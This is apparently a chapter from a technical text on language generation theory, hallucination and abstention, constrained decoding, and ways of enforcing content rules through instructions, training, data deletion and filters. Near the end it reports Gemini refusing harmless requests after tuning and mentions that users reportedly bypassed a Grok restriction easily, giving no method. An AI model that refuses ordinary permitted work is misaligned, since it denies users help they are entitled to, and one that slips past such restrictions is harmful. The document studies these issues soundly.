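A model that declines whenever it might be wrong produces fewer valid outputs. Another branch of theory studies this tradeoff without using probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan describe a game between a program and an opponent. Both have the same numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. Each language is an infinite set of strings. The opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the program must output one that the opponent has not yet revealed. The program wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language.

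Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can win for every such list. This was unexpected, because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that for some lists no program can work out which language the opponent picked. Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language, because a program can stick to strings that belong to many candidate languages.

An example with numbers in place of strings shows how much that caution leaves out. Let language A contain every positive whole number, and let language B_n contain the numbers from 1 to n plus all the powers of two. If the opponent has revealed the numbers from 1 to 100, both A and B_100 fit. A cautious program that outputs only powers of two is never wrong, because they belong to every language on the list. But if the language is A, the program covers only 20 of the first million numbers.

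A program that risks mistakes can do much better. Suppose the opponent reveals numbers in increasing order, but postpones any that the program has already output. Each time the opponent reveals a new largest number that is not a power of two, the program outputs the next such number above it. If the language is A, the two take turns, and the program outputs about half of all the numbers. If the language is B_n, the opponent has no numbers above n to reveal except powers of two, so the program makes at most one mistake before it returns to powers of two.

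Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, recount their earlier proof that one program can always cover at least half of the chosen language, counted along a fixed ordering of its strings, while making only finitely many mistakes. No program can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal strings before the program outputs them. If the program may output three strings for each one revealed, the guaranteed share rises to three quarters.

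*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, 2024) considers a stricter kind of breadth, in which the program must eventually be able to output every remaining valid string and no invalid one. This is usually impossible. In the example, once the program is ready to output any number, the opponent can reveal only powers of two until the program limits itself to some B_n, which it must do in case B_n is the answer. The opponent then reveals a larger number and starts again, and can eventually reveal all of A without the program ever settling on A. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid outputs or misses some valid ones. Researchers call the second failure "mode collapse".

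Negative examples remove the obstacle. If the opponent also has to say which numbers are not in the language, the statement "101 is not in it" rules out A at once. When every string eventually gets such a label, every wrong candidate eventually conflicts with one, so a program that always follows the first candidate without a conflict will end up with the right language. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that breadth and validity are then compatible for every numbered list, and suggest that feedback after pretraining, which marks some outputs as bad, could provide such labels. Similarly, the models that Ahmed and colleagues trained on images learned to decline only from examples in which the image was blank or wrong. But the proof needs labels for all possible outputs, and real feedback covers only a tiny fraction of them.

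A program can cover half of a language and still leave out whole topics. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure breadth within every sufficiently large region of the language. They found that the best possible guarantee then depends on the structure of the list of candidate languages, and that for some lists it is zero. If a single ordering describes the strings, one program can achieve the best possible guarantee for every candidate language at once. If the description takes two or more dimensions, as when software represents each text by several numbers, there may be no such program. A program that does as well as possible for one language may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which to favour.

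Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, instead let the program keep making mistakes indefinitely, as real models do, provided that the mistakes stay below a fixed share of its outputs. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that a program can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For another collection, no program can cover more than a vanishing share of the language, even with unlimited errors. Accepting more false outputs therefore does not always allow more variety. These collections are too large to arrange in a numbered list, whereas any set of languages that computer programs can describe fits in one, because the programs themselves can be numbered. The results therefore have little direct bearing on practical systems.

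All of these theorems allow the program unlimited computing power and put no limit on how long it takes to stop making mistakes. A user also cannot tell whether it has stopped making them.

### Whether false outputs are inevitable

Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples without restrictions could produce any false statement. Hallucination is inevitable in that sense, but Kalai and Vempala point out that the chance could be too small to matter, so the important question is how often it happens. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate applies only to models that match their training text, and they state that it does not make hallucination inevitable.

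Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Similarly, in the example of 1,000 people, if the model replaces every statement about the 200 unknown people with "I don't know", δ rises to 0.20 and the lower bound disappears. OpenAI accordingly answers the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by noting on its web page that models can abstain when uncertain. In the game with languages, the program cannot abstain because it has to output a string at every turn, but even there it can eventually stop making mistakes if it gives up some breadth.

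Abstention solves the problem in principle, but much less well in practice, because a model has to decline the right questions. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment removed about two thirds of the false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered each model's share of correct answers by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors were answers the model gave consistently, like the wrong date that comes back every time at temperature zero, so asking the same model again cannot expose them.

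A search engine helps a model with published facts, but not with an unlisted birthday, and when a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. False statements are easier to avoid when the user supplies a document and asks about its contents. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a text it has been given, because a program that can check statements against the text can discard those that fail.

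## What enforcing a format does and does not guarantee

Software that receives a model's output usually needs it in a fixed form. A program can check the form from the text alone, which it cannot do for truth. The most common form is JSON, a text format that puts named fields and their values between braces. A schema specifies which fields a JSON record must have and what type of value each one takes. Engineers can also write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts, which can describe an entire programming language.

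### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding applies these rules at every token. The program finds the admissible tokens, which are those that could follow the text so far and still lead to a valid text. It masks all the others by setting their scores to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the masked tokens a probability of zero and renormalises the rest, scaling their probabilities to sum to one. The program draws the next token from these probabilities as usual. The end marker is admissible only when the text is complete.

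Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every output finished in this way fits the grammar, because each token keeps a valid ending within reach and the model can stop only at a valid ending. The proof does not cover a record cut off by a length limit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding for JSON, but *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that each service supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. Anthropic's, for example, rejects schemas that refer to themselves, which are the usual way to describe comments whose replies can have replies.

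The guarantee concerns form only. Suppose that a father of two writes "Book a room in Lisbon for the night of 14 May 2027", meaning a room for his family of four, and that the schema requires a city, a date and a whole number of guests. When the model reaches the number of guests, it gives "2" a probability of 0.45, "1" a probability of 0.15, and "null", JSON's word for an empty value, a probability of 0.40. Because "null" is not a whole number, the program masks it. After renormalising, "2" has a probability of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, and the likely result is

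```
{"city": "Lisbon", "check_in": "2027-05-14", "guests": 2}
```

Every field is present and has the right type, so the format check passes and the hotel prepares a room for two. The mask also removed "null", the one output that would have shown that the number was missing. A schema that allows "null" would have kept that output available, but the model could still have written "2". Catching that error would take a separate check on the value.

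### How masking changes the mix of valid outputs

Masking also affects how often each valid output appears. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without masking, it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| Start | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Valid outputs, as a share of all outputs | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
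|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9.0% | 91% | 10% |

A begins 9% (0.009/0.099) of the valid outputs the model produces without masking, but 90% of those it produces with masking. The mask allows both A and B as first tokens because each has at least one valid ending, so it doesn't change their probabilities. After A, the mask forces the model towards an ending it would otherwise have written one time in a hundred.

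*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model has to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a widely used software library. It gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which older versions of PyTorch used but version 2.0 does not, and 19.21% to the current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The unrelated function `matrix_power` gets 0.20%. Under masking, `matrix_power` comes out 57.70% of the time, and the resulting code calls a real function that calculates the wrong thing. The mask allows the token "matrix" because some current functions start with it, and by the time it blocks "rank", the program can no longer go back.

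The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by a second factor:

p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Here v is a candidate token, the prefix is the text so far, and h is the probability that the model, continuing from that point without constraints, produces a valid output. In the example, h is 0.099 before the first token, 0.01 after A and 0.90 after B. The corrected probability of A is 0.90 × 0.01/0.099, or 9%, and that of B is 0.10 × 0.90/0.099, or 91%. Alpay and Senturk show that masking gives the correct probabilities at a given step exactly when h is the same for every admissible token. If A and B each led to a valid output 1% of the time, masking would give the correct probabilities for the first token, even though valid outputs would be rare.

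Computing h is difficult because it is a sum over every valid continuation, and there are usually too many to list. The program could estimate h by sampling continuations from the model and counting the valid ones. But after A, it would need 100 samples on average to find one valid continuation, and it would have to repeat the estimate for every admissible token at every step.

Rejection sampling does not need h. The program lets the model write a complete output without a mask, discards it if it is invalid, and tries again. The valid outputs have exactly the right shares, because discarding the others does not change their relative probabilities. Here 9.9% of outputs are valid, so the program needs about ten draws on average, but other tasks need far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 8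 billion parameters to write test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 scripts fitted the grammar, an average of 250 draws for each usable script, and there is no upper limit on how long any one might take.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use masking only to propose drafts. Their method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts with a masked output w. Like Karan and Du's method, it repeatedly rewrites the end of a draft, here from a random point and under the mask, and it accepts each new version w′ with probability

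min{1, P(w′)·q(w | w′) / (P(w)·q(w′ | w))}

P is the unmasked model's probability for the whole text, and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current draft is w. The total probability of all valid texts, which nobody can compute, would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Every draft is valid, and the shares move steadily towards the correct ones with more rounds.

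To estimate the speed in the A/B example, suppose that each start has only one valid ending and that the program rewrites the whole text in every round. A draft that starts with A then switches to B with a probability of 10% per round, and a draft that starts with B switches to A with a probability of 1%. The share of A falls from 90% to 34% after ten rounds and to 17% after twenty. Rejection sampling would do better here because it gives the exact shares after about ten draws. MCMC is more attractive when valid outputs are as rare as the SQLite scripts, and it can always return a valid draft when time runs out. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their MCMC scripts as starting material for automatic bug-hunting programs, which reached more of the software's code with them than with scripts from masking.

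AdapTrack, a method by Li, Li and Li, backtracks when masking has led it into an unlikely branch. In the PyTorch example, the mask blocks nearly all of the model's probability after "matrix_". AdapTrack then recalculates the probability of starting with "matrix", which drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It keeps that token with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or 0.9%, and otherwise chooses a different one. The table gives the share of tasks that DeepSeek Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, solved at the first attempt.

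| Test | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed library functions, artificial examples | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Renamed library functions, real code | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| General programming (HumanEval) | 44.7% | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| General programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

The first row shows the largest gain in the experiments, on a test designed to target this weakness. The test uses 419 functions from an old version of the TensorFlow library that have longer names in the new version, so the model tends to start with a name that no longer works. The gains on general programming are a few percentage points.

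Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate h with a small separate model. A masking program already tracks the text's position in the grammar, for example inside a bracket or halfway through an operator's name. Özgü and colleagues let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, and recorded this position at every token and whether each output ended validly. They then trained a simple statistical model on these records to predict the chance of a valid ending for each candidate token. Both steps happen once per grammar, and the training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies each admissible token's probability by its predicted chance of a valid ending.

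Özgü and colleagues measured the remaining distortion by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For masking in the A/B example, it would be about 1.8. Across 14 small grammars for formulas, the average was 0.16 for masking and 0.04 for the corrected version. Masking took 3.0 seconds per output and the corrected version took 2.5. ASAp, a 2024 method that learns from dead ends by sampling repeatedly, averaged 0.35 and took 16.6 seconds, although they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it was slow. The correction was less reliable for database queries. They tested only four, and on the one that combined two tables, plain masking was closer to the target. A low divergence also means only that the outputs follow the model's own relative probabilities for valid texts, and the model may give a wrong text a higher probability than a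 correct one.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. The model writes several outputs under the mask, and training rewards those to which a copy from before this training, running without the mask, assigns a high probability given the input. Because probability alone favours generic answers, a second reward depends on how well that copy can reconstruct the input from the output. The training needs no correct answers. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, it raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking that always picked the most likely allowed token. The largest gain was 22.8 points, for turning English sentences into the written labels used for signs in sign language.

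After this training, generation takes no more computation than ordinary masking, but a new grammar requires a new round of training. The trained model also does not always beat a plain search. In a test of finding names in news text, the largest model without this training scored 85.7 when the program kept three drafts in parallel and returned the most likely one, while the trained model scored 78.7 without such a search.

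Exact correction is feasible in one setting, when a diffusion language model writes in a format that a finite automaton can check. Such a model starts with a text of blanks and fills in several positions at once, so masking from left to right does not work. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a program that fills the two positions independently can also produce "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this by using the automaton, which reads a text one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The current state alone determines which endings are valid. Within one step of the diffusion model, the probabilities at each position are also independent of the tokens drawn at the others. The program can therefore calculate h for every position and state by working backwards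 from the end of the text, and the work grows linearly with the text's length instead of exponentially.

On a test of tool calls written in JSON, enforcing the format raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Dream from 63.9% to 71.5% when it chose the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. It added 4% to the running time in a test on 200 examples. On small Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, although the format fixed only the layout and the digits already given, not the rules of Sudoku. Before that, most of the model's errors had been in the layout. On mathematical word problems, accuracy barely changed, from 39.9% to 40.2%.

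The calculation is exact only within each step, so the finished texts may still appear in different proportions than they do among the model's own valid outputs. It also does not extend to full grammars, such as those that allow brackets to nest to any depth, because an automaton has a fixed number of states and cannot count unlimited levels of nesting.

### Whether format rules make answers worse

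Researchers have also studied whether requiring a format makes the answers themselves worse. An engineer who requires JSON adds format instructions to the prompt and may also use a program that masks tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of each separately for ten models and four formats, on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

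On the first three tasks, the six models with downloadable weights lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. When masking also enforced the format, they lost 2.3 to 8.7 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request causes most of the loss, because the model has to reason and produce valid structure in the same text. In their paired comparison, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and masking by 1.6.

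Newer commercial models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a format than without one. GPT-5.4-nano also did better when the prompt only asked for a format, but it lost 15.9 points on average when OpenAI's service enforced the format. Almost all of that loss came from formats other than JSON.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An engineer using the Llama model has good reason to compare accuracy with and without enforcement before relying on it.

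Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer fits the format, then

probability under masking = probability without masking / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z_t is the total probability of the admissible tokens at step t of generating the correct answer. Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by their product raises the probability of the correct answer or leaves it unchanged.

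This is compatible with the distortion in the A/B example. Suppose the correct answer is the only valid output that starts with B. The model writes it 9% of the time without masking and 10% of the time with masking, so accuracy rises, consistent with the proof. But rejection sampling would return the correct answer 91% of the time. The proof compares masking with unconstrained generation, where every invalid output counts as wrong, so it doesn't establish that masking makes good use of what the model has learned.

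The disagreement is probably due in part to how researchers score invalid outputs. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so they searched for the answer even in outputs that did not parse. A correct answer in broken JSON can therefore still count as correct in their study, which means masking can raise the score less by repairing the format. The stricter scoring is the relevant one for software that crashes on a malformed record.

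Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models and found that, with the same prompt and format, masking either maintained accuracy or improved it by up to 17.4%. The most consistent gains came from rules that also excluded impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number or a certain length. Rules about meaning are much harder to write in this form.

The proof fails when the correct answer does not fit the format. In the hotel booking, the correct value was "not stated", which the schema did not allow. The AdapTrack experiments had a similar problem when StarCoder2, another programming model, wrote code under a checking program that was supposed to block only type errors. Its accuracy on MBPP fell from 56.7% without the constraint to 52.1% with masking, and AdapTrack recovered only half of the loss. Li and colleagues attribute this to the checking program, which rejected some correct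 code.

How much a format lowers a model's score also depends on how difficult the task is for that model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that one JSON schema made no difference to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% with or without it, while the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 points on the same task. Haiku scored 80.7% when given an equally detailed instruction in prose, so prompt length did not cause the drop. On competition mathematics, a harder task, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that results for one schema and task do not carry over to another.

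*The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters often need to write down intermediate results, and that a rigid schema forces these into fields designed for software. It warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema", which is harder to notice than broken JSON because nothing crashes.

The most effective remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and format the answer afterwards, either in a second request or after hidden reasoning. Lee and colleagues report that this recovers most of the lost accuracy, whereas adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt does not. It also helps with writing. When Qwen3-32B wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, another model rated the quality 6.8 points lower than when it wrote in plain text. Writing the text first and converting it to LaTeX in a second request reduced the loss to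 0.5 points. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the loss fell from 13.7 points to 6.1.

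## Why rules about content are hard to enforce

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos, which used a classifier to sort pictures by what they showed, kept labelling him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and deleted the label. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it also deleted "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", and searches for these words returned nothing when Wired tried them in 2018. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reported the same gap in 2023. Deleting the label meant that people could no longer search for their pictures of real gorillas, and it did not improve the classifier's ability to tell people from animals. But it did prevent the app from labelling anyone a gorilla again, because the classifier could no longer choose that label.

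In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced a racially diverse group when asked for a picture of German soldiers of the Nazi era, and it added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup reported. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, for example when a user asks for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range is wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

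Google could not delete the offending pictures as it had deleted the label, because there are too many possible pictures to list and whether one is acceptable depends on the request. A picture of a Black man in eighteenth-century clothes suits a request for sailors in a port of that time, but not a request for a Founding Father.

Other companies have since switched off whole classes of requests. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI paused recreations of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app Sora 2, including respectful ones, after his daughter objected to demeaning videos. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI blocked its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that the block also applied to paying subscribers. Some users try to evade such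 restrictions, and TechSpot mentioned reports that this one was easy to bypass.

Blocking a class of requests requires recognising them, and a request can be worded in as many ways as an answer. In January 2026, Google removed the AI-written summaries above its search results for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. The Guardian had found that the summaries gave numbers without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. According to TechBriefly (2026), the search "lft reference range" still brought up a summary at first, but no longer did several hours after the story appeared. Google could remove that summary quickly because journalists had told it which words to try.

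An operator that wants to keep a feature running can instead give the model written instructions, change its training, or filter its output.

### How reliably models follow instructions

Instructions such as "never recommend a dose" reach a language model as extra tokens before the user's question. The model computes p(answer | instructions, question) instead of p(answer | question). This can make an unwanted answer much less likely, but unlike the masks that enforce a format, it does not set any token's probability to zero.

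Researchers usually test how well models follow instructions with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. The best-known test, IFEval, has 25 types of rule, and many leading models score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those types. The researchers wrote 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on these.

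In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to twelve rules at a time. In one prompt, the four rules for an essay on renewable energy were to avoid the letter "e", write three paragraphs, use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The table shows five of the models. The first two columns of figures are averages over all prompts, and the last is the number of rules at which fewer than half of the answers followed every rule.

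| Model | Rules obeyed | Answers obeying every rule | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 rules |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% | 2 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 rules |

Across all 15 models, the chance of obeying any one rule started at about 72% and fell by about 8% of its value with each rule added. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another, and concluded that the chance of a perfect answer is roughly the product of the chances for each rule. A model that obeys each of eight rules 90% of the time would therefore obey all eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The same calculation fails for the pooled figures,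 since 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. This is probably because the pooled figures combine strong and weak models, and the strong ones produced most of the perfect answers.

Telling the models to plan before writing did not help. Having them correct their own answers, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules. GPT-5.5's large lead over GPT-5.2 suggests that using a better model helps more than these techniques, and newer models may score higher.

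Rules about content are mostly prohibitions, which seem to be easier to follow than these results suggest. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided a list of forbidden words 95% of the time when that was its only rule, but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models had to follow rules while solving a second task. Overall compliance fell by 2% to 21%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Even so, GPT-4o used a forbidden word in one answer in twenty, and forbidding a meaning is much harder than forbidding a word. For example, a chatbot told not to write "overdose" could still tell someone to take ten tablets.

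The other results in Kutomanov's review are less encouraging for operators with long lists of rules. With 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt. On instructions taken from real applications, the best model followed every instruction in fewer than 30% of cases. Over a conversation of 50 turns, compliance with even a single rule fell by more than 11%. In another of the reviewed studies, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%, so an operator can recover much of the loss with little effort.

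Whether a model follows a rule also depends on the wording of the prompt. When researchers gave credit only if a model followed every one of several close variants of a prompt, GPT-5's score dropped by 18.3%, the smallest drop of any model they tested. An operator who tests a rule with one phrasing will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably the model follows it.

### How training changes the odds

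Training can make a model less likely to produce unwanted answers even without instructions. In one common method, a program scores each answer y to a question x with a reward r, which is negative for unwanted answers. Training raises the average reward but also keeps the model close to its earlier version, so that it does not lose its other abilities. For each question, the aim is to maximise

average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

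π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the answer before this training and π(y|x) the probability afterwards. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions used earlier for masking, and β sets how much it costs to move away from the earlier model. Written as a sum over all answers, this is

Σ π(y|x) × [r − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β ln(exp(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

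−β Σ π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β)))

The products π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β) do not sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*. The whole expression then becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the new model. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible result of the training is therefore

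π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose that an unwanted answer has a probability of 1% before training, that its reward is −5, that every other answer has a reward of 0, and that β is 1. The unwanted answer's weight becomes 0.01 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0000674, and the other answers keep a combined weight of 0.99. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the unwanted answer has a probability of about 68 in a million. A reward of −16 would lower that to about one in a billion. No finite penalty can reduce it to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

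The same penalty has less effect on questions that lead strongly towards the unwanted answer. If the earlier model gave that answer 90% of the time, the trained one still gives it 5.7% of the time:

0.9 × e⁻⁵ / (0.1 + 0.9 × e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.057

A low average can therefore hide a high rate on a few questions.

The result also depends on whether the scoring program recognises unwanted answers. Suppose that it overlooks a tenth of them, so that 0.9% of answers get the penalty and 0.1% get none. After training, unwanted answers make up about 0.107% of the total, nearly 16 times as many as with perfect scoring, and almost all are of the kind the program overlooks. A larger penalty would leave those untouched. It would also suppress harmless answers that the program penalised by mistake, which would look to users like Gemini's refusals of harmless requests. (Raghavan does not say how Google tuned Gemini,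 so the cause there may have been different.)

The formula describes the best possible result, which real training only approximates. Training can penalise only the answers that the model produces during the training run. If a run samples a million answers, an answer with a probability of one in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing.

Pyatkin and colleagues used this kind of training to make models better at following checkable rules, with a program giving the reward. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, whose rule types were part of the training. On new rule types it rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so the model still broke more than half of the unfamiliar rules. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues explain that models trained this way tend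 to prioritize the rule over the task. For example, a tiramisu recipe that must not repeat any word may obey the rule but be useless as a recipe.

### Why removing training data leaves gaps

Developers can also delete examples of unwanted outputs before training, but this may not prevent them, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. The food delivery company Just Eat tried generating pictures for menus in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Bacon Floating in Cola and Chips Baked Into Muffins* describes the picture for "bacon and egg soda", a breakfast sandwich made with Irish soda bread, which showed bacon and egg in a glass of cola. A listing for "Garlic Bread Plane", a misspelling of "plain", got an aeroplane made of toasted garlic bread. Probably nobody had photographed either. To make the first picture impossible by deletion, a developer would have to remove all bacon or all cola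 from the training data, and then the program couldn't illustrate ordinary menus.

The generative spam filter shows the effect in numbers. Of its 200 spam messages, 60 contain "prize". Suppose that 40 contain "winner", that 10 of these contain both words, and that the engineer deletes those 10 to stop the model from writing both in one message. Of the remaining 190 messages, 50 contain "prize" and 30 contain "winner". The model draws each word independently, so the chance that a new spam message contains both is

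50/190 × 30/190 ≈ 0.042

About 4% of its spam, down from 6% before the deletion, will contain a combination that no longer appears in the training data. A large neural network learns which things tend to go together, so it would recombine them less freely. But it has to recombine them to some extent, or it could only reproduce pictures and sentences from its training data.

Deleting training data is even less useful when the user supplies part of the unwanted output. The people in the pictures Grok edited did not have to appear in its training data, because users uploaded the photographs. The training data only needed to show what people and swimwear look like in general.

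Deletion works better for isolated facts that follow no pattern, such as a private phone number. A model trained after every copy is removed from the training data can reproduce the number only by chance, though it may invent one that belongs to somebody else.

### What a filter catches and what it blocks by mistake

A filter is a discriminative model that decides whether the user may see a generative model's answer. Some operators use a second language model as the filter and limit it to a few labels. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge model to reply only "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether an answer breaks any rule in a list. The operator could then send every answer labeled "unsure" to an employee.

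Choosing the right label can still be difficult. In that prompt, every rule has one of five levels of authority. Nobody in the conversation can override a rule at the highest level, but the user's history or the context can be enough to set aside a rule at the lowest. The same answer may therefore break a rule in one conversation and not in another. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test for filters that apply written policies, includes exceptions that replace a rule under certain conditions and rules that apply only when something in the conversation triggers them.

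When bad outputs are rare, even an accurate filter can block more good outputs than bad ones. Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are bad. The filter catches 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 bad outputs and misses 10. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so only about 9% of the outputs it blocks are bad.

Most filters return a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which to block an output. A higher cut-off might catch 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flag 0.1% of the good ones.

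| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs stopped | 990 | 900 |
| Bad outputs missed | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs blocked | 9,990 | 999 |

The higher cut-off blocks 8,991 fewer good outputs than the lower one but lets through 90 more bad ones. The lower cut-off is therefore better only if one bad output does more harm than blocking about 100 good ones. That is plausible for instructions that could injure someone, but unlikely for a silly picture.

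The balance changes if bad outputs are common, for instance because many people use a program for something its operator wants to prevent. If 10% of the million outputs were bad, the filter with the lower cut-off would stop 99,000 of them and block only 9,000 good ones, but it would let 1,000 bad ones through. An operator in that position might reasonably switch off the whole class of requests.

A real filter may do much worse than the 99% in this example. Kutomanov describes a comparison by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model and an exact program checked answers that had to obey ten rules. The judge accepted 65.7% of the answers and the program only 21.3%, so at least 44.4% of all answers broke a rule and still passed the judge. That is more than half of the answers that broke a rule. These rules were about form, and some required counting, which language models do badly, so a filter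 for violent pictures could be much more accurate. However, an operator could replace this judge with the exact program, and no exact program exists for detecting demeaning or misleading content.

### Using several safeguards together

Developers can reply that no single measure has to be perfect. In the example above, training reduced the frequency of an unwanted answer from 10,000 in a million to 68. If a filter then catches 99% of those, fewer than one in a million reaches a user. Written instructions would lower the number further. Public tests of the individual measures partly support this argument. Repeating an instruction often restored most of the lost compliance, and training on checkable rules cut failures on familiar rules by more than half. OpenAI's training on missing images had a similar effect, although its later models lost part of the gain.

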